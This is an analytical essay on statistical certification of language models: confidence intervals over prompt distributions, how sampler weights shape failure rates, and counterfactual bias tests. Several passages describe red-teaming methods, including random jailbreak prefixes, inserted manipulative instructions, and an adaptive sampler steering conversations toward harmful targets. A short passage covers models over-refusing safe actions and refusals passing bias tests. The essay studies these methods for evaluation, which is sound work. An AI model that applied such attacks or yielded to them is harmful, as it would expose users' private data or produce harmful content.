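# Prompt distributions as targets for language model certification

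## What a certificate over a prompt distribution claims

Statistical certification puts bounds on how often a language model misbehaves. A tester writes a program that generates random prompts, then sends a batch of them to the model. An automatic test marks each response as acceptable or unacceptable. The tester uses these marks to compute a confidence interval, usually at the 95% level, for the model's success rate over all the prompts the program could have produced. A group around Isha Chaudhary and Gagandeep Singh at the University of Illinois has published such work since 2024, on properties including social bias and answering questions from supplied text.

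The interval is the certificate. The prompt distribution and the acceptance test together make up the specification. Both terms come from the older field of neural network verification, which required a much stronger guarantee.

### From every input to a probability

Neural network verification sets out to prove that a trained network has some property on every input in a region. The standard example is an image classifier. Take a photograph x₀ that the network f labels correctly, let every pixel vary by up to a small amount ε, and prove that no image in the resulting region gets a different label:

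f(x) = f(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

The region contains far too many images to try one by one, so a verifier works on the network's weights. Some verifiers use a constraint solver, which is exact but slow. Others pass the whole region through the network layer by layer and, at each layer, compute a simple shape that encloses every possible output. If the final shape contains only outputs that give the correct label, the property holds. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the incorrect outputs may be ones the network can really produce or may have been included only because the shapes are approximate. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) found that exact methods did not scale to the best networks and approximate ones were too loose.

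Neural network verification is still an active field, with an annual contest that compares tools for scalability and speed on standard hardware (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2025 contest drew eight teams and used 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

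For a chatbot, the corresponding claim would be that the response is acceptable for every prompt, or at least for every prompt in some large class. The certification papers give two reasons for not trying to certify this. One is that the claim is nearly always false. People keep finding prompts that get past a model's safety training, and one such prompt refutes a claim about all prompts. Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024), in *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, write that yes-or-no certificates "can be trivially invalidated" because failures are so easy to construct.

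The other reason is that existing verifiers are poorly suited to large language models. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* that these verifiers need access to the weights, which the makers of models such as GPT-4 do not release, and lose so much precision on large models that their results are inconclusive. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) add in *Lumos*, which presents a programming language for writing specifications, that new architectures now appear too fast for anyone to build a verifier for each.

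Better verifiers might one day overcome the obstacle of scale, but no verifier can prove a universal claim that is false. For a narrow enough set of prompts, the claim could well be true. If so, only the limits of current verifiers prevent a proof. *BEAVER* (2025) already describes a verifier that computes bounds free of statistical error for a language model on one given prompt.

The target in the certification papers is instead the probability of an acceptable response to a prompt drawn at random from a stated distribution. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, had already taken this approach with ordinary networks. Their tool tests a network until the tests suffice to establish a probabilistic property. It needs no access to the weights, and it produced certificates for large networks on which the verifiers of the time were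 inconclusive.

A certificate over a prompt distribution gives a weaker guarantee against attackers than a proof over a region, which rules out any failure there. A model with a success probability of 0.99 still fails on 1% of the distribution, and the certificate does not identify where those failures lie. Someone looking for failures also does not draw prompts at random. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in LLMCert-B, their system for certifying bias. Its specifications concern average-case behaviour because the prompts in them are not provably the worst ones.

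### Four things that fix the probability

Write D for the prompt distribution. The tester draws n prompts independently from D, runs the model on each, applies the automatic test (the detector), and counts k successes. These trials estimate

p = Pr(the detector accepts the model's response to a prompt drawn from D)

Nobody can compute p by checking every prompt. Chaudhary and colleagues estimate that there are roughly 10^10,000 possible prompts for a context of about 2,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). But p still has a definite value, and four choices determine it.

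The distribution D determines which prompts can occur (its support) and how much weight each of them has. Two distributions with the same support can have very different failure rates if their weights differ. In practice D exists as a program, the sampler, and LLMCert-B accepts any sampler whose draws are independent and come from the same distribution. This condition also affects the outside tools that take part in a trial. The *Lumos* paper requires that these tools carry nothing over from one run to the next and that their behaviour on a given input not drift. If another language model acts as the detector, it needs a fresh session for each trial, because memory of earlier cases would make the trials dependent and the interval would lose its guarantee.

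A certificate also depends on the model, its decoding settings and whatever else surrounds it. Language models usually pick each token at random from a computed distribution, so the same prompt can pass once and fail the next time, and p averages over that randomness too. The LLMCert-B experiments ran at temperature 1.0, a standard amount of randomness, and let the model choose among the ten most probable tokens at each step. Varying both settings on Mistral 7B barely changed the average bounds, which is reassuring for that model under these specifications but does not establish a general result. The researchers also queried Google's Gemini with its safety filters off to study the model's own training, so the Gemini certificates do not apply to Gemini with the filters on. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which certifies models that oversee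 other models, lists what must stay unchanged between certification and use: the generating model's weights, its decoding procedure, its system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a user's message) and the prompt distribution. Anyone who changes the certified distribution has to compute the certificate again.

The detector matters because p is the probability that the detector accepts a response, which may differ from the probability that a careful reader would. One of LLMCert-B's two bias detectors matched human judgment in 76% of cases. Drawing more samples doesn't correct the detector's errors, because it only narrows the interval around the detector's acceptance rate. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that pooling many observations smooths out some of the error, which seems right only when errors in opposite directions cancel. This detector caught only half of the cases that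 annotators considered biased, and Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that the bounds would have been lower with a perfect detector.

Last comes the rule for counting a success, which includes the decision about what one trial is. In the question-answering certificates a trial is one prompt, and it succeeds if the model picks the right option. In the bias certificates a trial is a counterfactual prompt set, a group of prompts that are identical except for the demographic term in them. The model L answers each prompt separately, and the detector d looks at all the answers together:

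p = Pr over sets P drawn from D that d(L(P₁), …, L(Pₛ)) = 0

where 0 stands for "no bias found". If the model refuses to answer either prompt of a pair, the pair typically counts as unbiased.

*Lumos* includes a specification for three-turn conversations in which a trial succeeds only if all three responses are safe. If each turn were safe with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the whole conversation would pass with probability 0.95³, or about 0.86. Both "95% safe" and "86% safe" would then be true descriptions of the same model. *BEAVER* instead counts a prompt as risky if the model's probability of producing a forbidden output exceeds a threshold, such as 10% for revealing an address from the leaked Enron emails. The verdict for each prompt is exact, and only the step from the sampled prompts to the whole distribution is statistical.

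### The Clopper–Pearson interval

To get an interval for p from k successes in n draws, these papers usually use the method Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The interval contains every value of p under which the observed count would not be too surprising. A 95% interval allows a 2.5% probability of error at each end. The lower limit is the value of p at which k or more successes would occur with probability 2.5%, and any smaller p would make so high a count even less likely. The upper limit is the value at which k or fewer successes would occur with probability 2.5%. If every draw succeeds, the upper limit is 1.

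The case where nothing goes wrong is easy to do by hand. If p is the true success rate, 50 successes in 50 independent draws have probability p⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 0.025 gives

lower limit = 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.929

So a model that passes all 50 trials may still fail on up to about 7.1% of the distribution, and the data do not exclude it. With 250 successes in 250 draws the lower limit is 0.025^(1/250), about 0.985, which leaves failure rates up to about 1.5%. The same method gives the other rows here:

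| Successes | Draws | 95% interval for p | Failure rates not excluded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 50 | 0.355 to 0.645 | 35.5% to 64.5% |
| 49 | 50 | 0.894 to 0.999 | 0.1% to 10.6% |
| 50 | 50 | 0.929 to 1 | 0 to 7.1% |
| 250 | 250 | 0.985 to 1 | 0 to 1.5% |
| 3,688 | 3,688 | 0.999 to 1 | 0 to 0.1% |

The interval does not depend on the size of the support. Because the trials estimate a single proportion, fifty draws give the same interval whether D contains a thousand prompts or more than anyone could ever run. Certification therefore takes little compute, even over an enormous support.

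The number of draws limits how high a certificate's lower limit can be. With 50 draws it cannot exceed 0.929, however good the model, and two models that pass every trial get the same interval even if one fails a hundred times as often across the whole distribution. LLMCert-B uses 50 draws, and the justification is a test on Mistral 7B in which the average bounds changed little with more. LLMCert-C, the question-answering system, uses 250. Fifty may be enough to show that a model is poor, as the top row of the table suggests, but it is too few to rule out a failure that occurs once in a thousand prompts, which would take about 3,700 draws without a failure. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty in bounding the probability of harmful responses. When they are rare, the sample often contains none, and the lower bound is then zero,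 which is useless.

The 95% means that, whatever the true value of p, at least 95% of the intervals computed this way will contain it. The actual percentage, called the coverage, is usually somewhat higher because counts are whole numbers. Chaudhary and colleagues checked this by simulation. For each of eleven values of p between 0 and 1, they generated 50 artificial trials, computed the interval, repeated this 1,000 times, and found coverage above 95% at every value. The statistics are therefore sound, provided that the draws are independent.

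### Local specifications

Most published certificates cover many narrow distributions rather than one broad one. A specification is local if all its prompts share some feature, and the certificate then holds only for prompts with that feature. In LLMCert-B, the shared feature is the pivot, a fixed set of prompts to which the sampler adds random prefixes. In LLMCert-C, every question may start from the same entity, such as a person or place, in a knowledge graph (a database of things and the relations between them). Alternatively, the questions may share a fixed pattern of relations while the entities change.

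The practice comes directly from image certification, where the region is a small neighbourhood of one photograph. In the LLMCert-C paper, Chaudhary and colleagues defend it by arguing that local specifications are tractable and easy to interpret. The LLMCert-B paper adds that local regions correspond to meaningful situations and that people who design adversarial inputs also work within them.

A pivot makes a language model's certificate readable because the reader knows which request the model was handling. But the prompt region lacks a justification that the image region had. When ε is small, a person sees the same picture throughout the image region, so the correct label cannot change and any change in the output is a mistake. Prompts that share a pivot are related, but they need not be close to each other or to anything people write. For example, adding 100 random tokens before a one-sentence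 request is not a small change in any ordinary sense. Only the variant of LLMCert-B that adds bounded noise to a jailbreak's numerical representation keeps a literal distance, and no user can type such a prompt.

The image verifier also proved its property for every point in the region, whereas the local certificate gives an average over the region, using weights that someone chose.

Certifying each local distribution separately produces many certificates. LLMCert-B uses 250 pivots from BOLD, a dataset of sentence openings, and 48 from the stereotype section of another benchmark, Decoding Trust. LLMCert-C uses 50 starting entities from the general-knowledge graph Wikidata5m. Each certificate has its own 5% risk of error, so about a dozen out of 250 could miss their true values. The papers mostly report the average lower limit and the average upper limit. These averages are useful summaries,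 but the 95% confidence level applies only to the individual certificates.

### What the confidence level covers

A confidence level accounts only for sampling error, the possibility that the n prompts drawn give better or worse results than D as a whole. It does not measure whether D was the right distribution to draw from.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) illustrates how much an error limit can depend on the prompt distribution. The paper studies models that state their confidence and answer on their own only when it is above a threshold. It sets the thresholds on ARC, a collection of school science questions, to keep the error rate among accepted answers to at most 20%. It then applies them without recalibration to TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. All five models exceeded the limit there, by 1.3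 to 30.6 percentage points. Both datasets consist of ordinary questions in plain English, and the ARC results would not have revealed which models would exceed the limit by the most.

The certificate's failure rate is 1 − p, the rate under D. Let q be the failure rate on the target population, meaning the prompts that a reader of the certificate cares about. Increasing n narrows the interval around p but does not change the difference between 1 − p and q. For any published certificate, we therefore have to determine whether the way D was built gives us some reason to think this difference is small, or at least to know its sign.

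## How the sampling program and its weights fix the failure rate

The certification papers define a prompt distribution by writing a probabilistic program, which is ordinary code that makes random choices. Each run yields one prompt, one counterfactual prompt set, or one conversation. The code fixes the probability of each possible output, although nobody writes these probabilities down.

### A program that generates prompts

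LLMCert-B and LLMCert-C describe their samplers in the notation of an existing probabilistic language, while Lumos is a language designed for this purpose. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that one-off scripts mix the property being tested with the details of running the test, so a small change requires a rewrite and only an engineer can check the result.

A Lumos program starts from a graph whose nodes and edges carry text. A node might be a drug, a question or an obstacle on a road. The program picks nodes one after another, keeps the piece of the graph they form (a subgraph) and puts their names into a sentence template. One example uses PrimeKG, a medical knowledge graph with over 100,000 nodes and about 4 million edges:

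1. Pick a drug.
2. Pick a disease that the drug treats.
3. Pick a disease for which the drug is contraindicated.
4. Ask which drug treats the first disease and is contraindicated for the second.

The full version adds background text about the drug and the two diseases, along with three wrong drugs as answer options.

Every "pick" uses the same construct, written sample(meas(S)), where S is the list of candidates. The function meas gives candidate i a weight wᵢ of zero or more, and sample divides by the total and draws:

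Pr(candidate i) = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₘ)

Equal weights, including all zeros, give a uniform choice. If a drug has several names, the template chooses among them in the same way.

The program's opening statement sets the permitted error, the number of runs and the statistical method. Lumos then runs the rest of the program that many times. Each run starts from the same initial state, so all the outcomes have the same distribution. Each run also gets its own stretch of random numbers. The runs must be independent of one another, but choices within a run can depend on each other, as the disease depends on the drug.

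Chaudhary and colleagues rewrite three kinds of earlier specification in Lumos: the gender-bias prompts of LLMCert-B, the medical questions of LLMCert-C, and harmful conversations from other work by the same group. Each conversation follows a path through a graph whose nodes are harmful questions and whose edges join questions with similar meanings. An adaptive variant chooses the next question based on the model's last answer, moving closer to a target, such as how to buy illegal drugs, if the model complied and further away if it refused.

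In the adaptive variant, the mix of questions depends on the model, because the program steers away from the target when the model refuses. Two models certified with the same program therefore face different prompts, and a gap between their certificates reflects both how they handle a given question and which questions they get.

### Support and weight

Much of the case for certification rests on how many prompts the distribution can produce. In LLMCert-B, a random prefix has 100 tokens, so a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10^450 possible prefixes. For LLMCert-C, Chaudhary and colleagues chose starting entities with so many paths around them that nobody could list all the questions. Compared with a benchmark of a few hundred items, this looks like an enormous gain in coverage.

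A large support is a good reason to sample instead of enumerating, but it does not make the sample representative of any other prompts. The binomial interval does not depend on the size of the support, and a program can reach a huge support by varying something irrelevant. Adding a random ten-digit number to one fixed question produces ten billion prompts that all contain the same question. Selecting for a large support can even narrow the coverage. Under the LLMCert-C rule, an entity with few links in a sparse part of Wikidata5m could never be a starting point, although people presumably ask about such entities too.

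In Lumos's privacy specification, changing the weights can greatly change how often each prompt occurs without changing which prompts are possible. The specification takes a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safety training) and, at each gap between its sentences, inserts any of 20 extra instructions, each with probability h. When h is 0.1, a gap gets two extra instructions on average, and 12% of gaps get none. When h is 0.9, the average is 18, and only about one gap in 10^20 gets none.

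### The failure rate as a weighted sum

Write D(x) for the probability of drawing prompt x, and s(x) for the probability that the detector accepts the model's response to it. The success probability under D is then

p_D = Σ D(x) s(x), summed over every x in the support

Now divide the support into groups that do not overlap, for example by topic. Let wⱼ be the total probability of group j, and pⱼ the success rate on prompts drawn from that group. Collecting the terms group by group gives

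p_D = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ

The weights add up to 1, so the failure rate has the same form:

1 − p_D = w₁(1 − p₁) + w₂(1 − p₂) + … + wₘ(1 − pₘ)

Take an invented model that fails on 1% of plain requests and on 40% of requests with a manipulative instruction attached. Three programs could produce exactly the same set of prompts and differ only in how often they attach the instruction:

| Weight of plain requests | Weight of manipulative requests | Overall failure rate |
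| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 40% = 20.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 40% = 36.1% |

With 250 draws each, the three programs' samples would typically include about 12, 51 and 90 failures. The 95% intervals for the failure rate would be roughly 2.5% to 8%, 16% to 26%, and 30% to 42%. These intervals don't overlap, but each is correct for its own program. Whoever writes the program can get any failure rate between 1% and 40% by choosing the weights, without changing the model or the support.

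The choice of weights matters more when failure rates differ more between groups. Moving a share Δ of the weight from one group to another changes the overall rate by Δ times the difference between their rates, which here is 39 percentage points. If the model failed equally often in every group, any weights would give the same overall rate. A tester can check how much the rates differ by certifying each group separately. But each group's rate is also a weighted sum over the prompts inside it, so the check depends on how well the prompts are divided into groups.

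### Driving scenes

The first new specifications in Lumos concern models that read images as well as text. The program draws a symbolic scene, such as "barrier ahead, heavy rain", and passes it to a driving simulator, which renders the view from the car. The model gets the picture with a yes-or-no question. Chaudhary and colleagues certified two models with 7 billion parameters each, Llava-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, on three questions in two kinds of weather, with 200 draws per specification. The intervals for the probability of a correct answer were:

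| Question | Correct answer | Llava, clear | Llava, heavy rain | Qwen2-VL, clear | Qwen2-VL, heavy rain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is a right turn possible? | Always yes | 0.89–0.96 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.78–0.88 | 0.03–0.10 |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Yes if there is a barrier | 0.19–0.30 | 0.58–0.71 | 0.49–0.61 | 0.79–0.90 |
| Does a building block the route? | Always no | 0.58–0.73 | 0.48–0.63 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.81–0.91 |

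Qwen2-VL's accuracy on right turns falls from 83% in clear weather to 6% in heavy rain. Chaudhary and colleagues describe the wrong answers as "incorrect and unsafe responses", but "unsafe" is harder to justify than "incorrect". In the example they print, the model cites poor visibility, and they comment that rain can make it more cautious than it needs to be. The road is clear in every right-turn scene, so the model fails only by advising against a turn it could safely have made, and a model that always said yes would score 100%.

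Because the two kinds of weather have separate certificates, readers can choose how much weight to give each. If half of all driving took place in heavy rain, Qwen2-VL would be right about 45% of the time on this question. If heavy rain made up 5% of driving, it would be right about 79% of the time. Reporting the groups separately was the better choice, because a single figure of 79% would have almost completely hidden the sharp drop in accuracy in heavy rain.

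The stopping question pools two kinds of scene. The program puts a barrier or an empty road ahead with equal probability, so a model that always answered "no" would be right half the time but let the car hit every barrier, and one that always answered "yes" would be right just as often but never let the car move. Qwen2-VL's interval in clear weather, 0.49 to 0.61, is consistent with either of these models or with one that guesses. Llava did worse in clear weather than either constant answer. On a road with a barrier in one scene out of a thousand, the model that always says "no" would score 99.9% and the other 0.1%. Equal weights are a sensible way to test both stopping for barriers and driving on when the road is empty, but the pooled rate doesn't show which of the two a model fails at.

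### Where the weights come from

Most of the choices in these programs are uniform, but the result depends on what they are uniform over. In the drug question, suppose every pick is uniform. A drug that treats one disease and is contraindicated for one other can produce one combination, while a drug that treats 10 and is contraindicated for 20 can produce 200. The program picks both drugs equally often, so the first drug's combination is 200 times as likely as any one of the second's. If the author instead listed all valid combinations and picked uniformly from the list, the second drug would come up 200 times as often as the first, although both programs are uniform and have the same support.

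LLMCert-C contains several choices of this kind. Its sampler picks path lengths uniformly, which Chaudhary and colleagues explain as a way to offset the greater number of short paths. They also wrote five to seven question templates for each medical specification. If the program picks uniformly among these, a clumsy wording gets the same weight as the one a doctor would use.

Another choice is how to sample distractors, which are passages of related but unhelpful text in the prompt. On Wikidata5m the sampler favours distractors close to the answer, because the researchers expected those to be harder. On PrimeKG it picks uniformly, because the question graphs lack the single ordering that such weighting needs. The difficulty of the distractors therefore depended on the structure of the data. On Wikidata5m, GPT-4o's average interval fell from 0.80–0.89 on clean prompts to 0.62–0.74 on prompts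 with distractors and shuffled text. A program that mixed the two kinds of prompt could give an average interval anywhere between these, depending on the share of each.

In the LLMCert-B paper, Chaudhary and colleagues write that the distribution from which jailbreaks come is unknown, so they construct one. They use uniform noise because they know of no noise distribution that would make a jailbreak stronger. They set by hand the probabilities of inserting an instruction or replacing a token. These choices are reasonable placeholders, but they enter the weighted sum just as measured frequencies would.

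### Averages over many certificates

A further distribution appears when authors average the limits of their local certificates, as LLMCert-B does across its 250 BOLD pivots. The average of the underlying success rates is

(p₁ + p₂ + … + p₂₅₀) / 250

This is a weighted sum that gives each pivot a weight of 1/250. It equals the success probability under a larger program that first picks one of the 250 pivots uniformly at random. Chaudhary and colleagues do not include that step in any specification or argue for it. They drew the pivots at random from BOLD's sentences about professions, so professions with more sentences in BOLD tend to get more total weight.

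The averaged limits also overstate the uncertainty in the average rate, because they reflect how uncertain a typical single certificate is. For Mistral 7B with mixed jailbreak prefixes, they are 0.22 and 0.42. But with 250 pivots and 50 draws each, there are 12,500 draws in total. Hoeffding's inequality, which Lumos offers as an alternative to Clopper–Pearson, would then give the average rate to within about 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence.

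Averaging can also hide a split between pivots, as it does in Lumos's privacy results. Chaudhary and colleagues took the first ten samples from a dataset of emails from the energy company Enron. Each base prompt lists some people's addresses and asks the model to continue with another person's. For each base prompt, the program draws 50 randomly assembled jailbreaks and puts each one in front of the prompt. BEAVER then computes bounds on the probability that the model does not reveal the address, and the empirical Bernstein bound, a statistical method for averages, extends these to the whole distribution of jailbreaks. The average lower and upper bounds were 0.39 and 0.90 for Llama 3.2 (3B), and 0.52 and 0.76 for Qwen3 (4B). The paper's headline claim that Qwen3 has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts comes from the 0.76 upper bound.

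The individual results look quite different. On seven of the ten base prompts the upper limit for Qwen3 is 1, so those certificates are compatible with no leaks at all. On the other three it is 0.2087. The average is

(7 × 1 + 3 × 0.2087) / 10 ≈ 0.763

The value 0.2087 is exactly the margin that the Bernstein method adds when all 50 draws give the same result, so BEAVER must have put the safe probability at practically zero on every draw for those three base prompts. The 24% therefore describes a model that, by BEAVER's measure, almost always leaks on three prompts and has no proven leak on seven. If the first ten emails had included two like these instead of three, the headline figure would have been 16%.

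The jailbreaks also don't affect that figure, since the average upper limit is 0.76 with or without them. When the researchers sampled one ordinary response per prompt and checked it, the interval for the safe probability was 0.94 to 0.99 for both models. They explain that sampled responses reflect only the default decoding settings, whereas BEAVER covers every possible output. This explanation seems incomplete, because three prompts out of ten that leak almost every time should lower the sampled rate to about 0.7.

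### What an explicit program makes possible

The best defence of constructed distributions is that they are written down, so a critic who dislikes a choice can find the line, change it and run the program again. Changing the rainy driving scenes to clear ones, for example, takes a one-line edit. Models are also less likely to have seen freshly drawn prompts in training than the questions in a published test set. Chaudhary and colleagues invite developers to replace the BOLD pivots with prompts from their own field, or to define a new distribution. Writing the programs need not be hard either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote correct Lumos programs for all the paper's specifications from English descriptions, after up to three rounds of revision to the descriptions. The programs had about half as many lines as their Python equivalents.

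A fixed test set also has weights. Each question counts equally, so a topic's weight depends on how many questions about it the compilers happened to collect, and often nobody can reconstruct why they chose that mix. A sampling program improves on this by making the weights explicit.

In Lumos, however, the weights are the part a reader is least likely to see, because the function meas is defined outside the program. The printed code for the stopping question shows that the sampler picks between a barrier and an empty road, but it doesn't give the odds. Those are in an appendix, where the English description that the researchers wrote for Claude includes the word "uniformly". Their instructions told Claude to write meas as a fixed word and leave the distribution to be supplied when the program runs. An auditor reading the program text can therefore check mostly the support, which is the set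 of prompts the sampler can produce.

You can also change the weights without a sampling program. If you have recorded the topic of each question in a fixed test set and whether the model got it right, you can reweight the average without querying the model again.

A weight may be visible in the program but have no reason behind it. Someone who doubts the even split between barriers and empty roads can change it, but choosing a replacement takes knowledge of real roads, which the program does not contain. Chaudhary and colleagues say that their LLMCert-C specifications are only for demonstration, and they work as demonstrations of a method. But the published rates, including Qwen3's 24%, depend on these demonstration weights.

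## Prompts that differ only in a demographic term

LLMCert-B certifies models for what Chaudhary and colleagues call counterfactual bias, a difference between a model's responses caused by changing the demographic group named in the prompt. The idea is adapted from counterfactual fairness, an older criterion under which a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group.

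### The definition

Each prompt Pᵢ has two parts: a demographic term Aᵢ, such as "woman", and the remaining text Xᵢ. Two or more prompts form a counterfactual prompt set if they meet three conditions:

1. The remaining text is identical in every prompt, so Xᵢ = Xⱼ for all i and j.
2. At least one prompt has a term that no other prompt in the set has, so the set covers more than one group.
3. An unbiased text generator f would respond to each prompt as if the term were absent, so f(Pᵢ) = f(Xᵢ) for every i.

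A program can check conditions 1 and 2 by comparing text. Condition 3 requires human judgment because nobody has an unbiased generator to run. It is meant to exclude requests such as one for advice on preparing to become a parent, where a man and a woman may properly get different answers.

Condition 3 excludes too much if read literally. An unbiased writer completing a sentence about a male accountant will probably write "he", but might not if "male" were removed. Some LLMCert-B prompts contain statements of the form "[group] have a drug problem", and without the group there is no claim to agree or disagree with. The definition works only if "the same response" means the same in substance, and the detector then has to determine what counts as the same.

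The property is relational, which in program verification means that it concerns several runs of a program together. Suppose a model describes a male engineer as brilliant and a female engineer as hard-working. A detector that checks one response at a time would pass both, because each description is harmless alone and only the comparison suggests a stereotype.

A certificate for this property also doesn't show which group a model favours. In one example with jailbreak prefixes, Mistral 7B and Gemini disparaged women while GPT-4 disparaged men, and each such pair of responses counts as one failure. A model with a success probability of 0.9 might favour men in every failure, women in every failure, or each equally often.

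### What varies and what stays fixed

Chaudhary and colleagues turned each of the 250 sentence openings from BOLD into two prompts that ask the model to complete the sentence, one for a male subject and one for a female subject. Each of the 48 stereotypes from Decoding Trust has one version about Black people and one about white people.

Every certificate uses 50 draws and 95% confidence. In each draw, the sampler puts the same random prefix in front of both prompts. The five open models got three certificates per pivot, one for each kind of prefix. The four closed models got two, because one kind of prefix, noise in the prompt's numerical representation, requires access to the model's internals. In total, there are 6,854 certificates and nearly 700,000 responses.

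Within a certificate, only the prefix varies randomly across the 50 draws, while the sentence, the instruction and the two demographic terms stay the same. So a BOLD certificate bounds how often a random prefix leads the model to treat "male" and "female" differently in one sentence. The confidence level does not extend to other sentences about the same profession, or to other words for the same gender. The experiments therefore involve hundreds of demographic prompts but do not sample from a population of them.

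The framework does not require this choice, because its general definition allows any distribution over counterfactual prompt sets. A sampler could draw a new sentence and new terms each time. A single certificate would then cover a collection of demographic prompts, but it would no longer show which sentence caused the problem.

### The two detectors

For the BOLD completions, Chaudhary and colleagues used a regard classifier, which scores how a text portrays the person it is about. The detector compares the scores of the two completions and reports bias if they differ by more than 0.85. If they don't, it checks each completion separately and reports bias if either score exceeds the same threshold. The extra check catches pairs that insult men and women alike, but it isn't relational, so a trial can fail without any difference between the groups.

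The Decoding Trust detector searches each response for phrases such as "I agree". It reports bias when the model agrees with the stereotype about at least one group but not about all of them. A model passes if it agrees that Black people have a drug problem and that white people do too. The two detectors treat equal insults in opposite ways, so "unbiased" means something different in each half of the results.

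Human annotators checked only the BOLD detector. They judged 490 pairs of completions, 70 from each of seven models, and the majority view of three annotators decided each pair. The detector matched their verdicts on 76% of the pairs. It caught half of the pairs they considered biased, and when it reported bias, they agreed 93% of the time. These figures imply that the annotators judged about 45% of the pairs biased and the detector flagged about 24%. The 76% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because a detector that never reported bias would have matched the annotators about 55% of the time.

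### Responses without a prefix

As a baseline, Chaudhary and colleagues ran each pair five times with no prefix at all. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are of historical interest:

| Model | Unbiased on BOLD (250 pairs) | Unbiased on Decoding Trust (48 pairs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna 7B | 99.9% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna 13B | 99.7% | 88.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 99.8% | 100.0% |
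| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.6% |

Every model scored above 99% on BOLD. The detector's low recall makes little difference to this result, because even if the detector missed half of the biased pairs here too, the lowest score would fall only from 99.2% to about 98%.

Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that the demographic prompts rarely produce bias by themselves and that the prefixes are essential for eliciting it. They regard the baseline as too optimistic for real-world use, but that depends on who sends the prompts. The baseline is the closer measurement for someone who types an ordinary request without a jailbreak. The low certificates for jailbreak prefixes describe the same pairs with an attack added. Both sets of numbers can be correct because they apply to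 different populations.

### Hard cases for the definition

Condition 3 excludes prompts where the demographic term should change the answer, and such prompts are common. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built 2,582 prompt pairs from public collections of user requests, health questions and facts about people. One language model wrote the pairs, and another sorted them under a policy that domain experts had helped to develop. It labelled 1,737 pairs (67%) invariant, meaning that both versions should get the same advice, as with cooking instructions. Another 379 (15%) were dependent, meaning that a correct answer has to differ, as with a request for notable female or male filmmakers, or a health question where the risk differs between groups. The remaining 466 (18%), such as requests for advice before a blind date, were agnostic,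 meaning that it is reasonable either to take the attribute into account or to ignore it.

Condition 3 therefore fails or is open to dispute for a third of these pairs. If a sampler drew from the whole collection and the detector flagged every difference in substance, a model that answered everything correctly would still fail on the 15% that are dependent. To filter those pairs out, someone must decide which differences are proper, and Demir and colleagues acknowledge that their labels rest on contestable value judgments. Hand-picked pivots avoid this problem, but the certificate then covers only requests whose right answer is undisputed.

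LLMCert-B also lets one word stand for a whole group. The definition lists several terms for each group, such as "woman" and "female", and the tester picks any one of them. A model may respond differently to "female", "woman" and "lady", and a certificate for one of these words does not cover the others. An easy fix would be for the sampler to draw a term from the list in every trial.

Names and dialect are harder to fit into the definition. A name can replace a label in a template, but it may also suggest age, class or religion, so a difference between the responses to two names may not come from gender or race. Dialect violates condition 1 because it affects vocabulary and grammar throughout a prompt, leaving no single term to swap while the rest of the text stays identical. Chaudhary and colleagues mention the penalties that speakers of African American English face in schools and when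 looking for housing, but their definition cannot express a test for that kind of harm.

With more than two groups, the meaning of the success probability changes. Suppose a model agrees with a stereotype with probability a, whichever group the prompt names, and suppose its answers are independent. The Decoding Trust detector reports bias whenever the answers are mixed, so for m groups

Pr(bias reported) = 1 − aᵐ − (1 − a)ᵐ

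With a = 0.5, this is 50% for two groups and 75% for three. With a = 0.05, it is about 10% for two groups and 40% for ten. This model treats every group alike, but adding groups makes it look worse. Chaudhary and colleagues noticed the effect when they certified Mistral 7B on Black, white and Asian people together. With noisy jailbreaks, the average interval dropped from 0.46–0.73 to 0.20–0.46. They attribute part of the drop to the detector. Certificates for different numbers of groups therefore can't be compared.

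Refusals cause the opposite problem by making a model look better. For GPT-4 on Decoding Trust, and for Claude and Llama, many pairs passed because the model declined to answer. Chaudhary and colleagues accept this as a valid defence against hostile prompts but would prefer a neutral, helpful answer. A model that refused everything would pass all 50 trials and get the best possible certificate. A pair can also pass when the model refuses only one of the two prompts. If it refuses to respond to the statement about Black people and disagrees with the one about white people, the detector finds no agreement in either response and reports no bias.

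### Do swap tests predict bias in realistic tasks?

Many critics accept that swap tests find differences but doubt that these differences predict how models behave in ordinary use. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) call evaluations "trick tests" when they use contrived scenarios designed more to bring out bias than to test a task people give to models. They compared three such tests of gender and occupation with three longer writing tasks.

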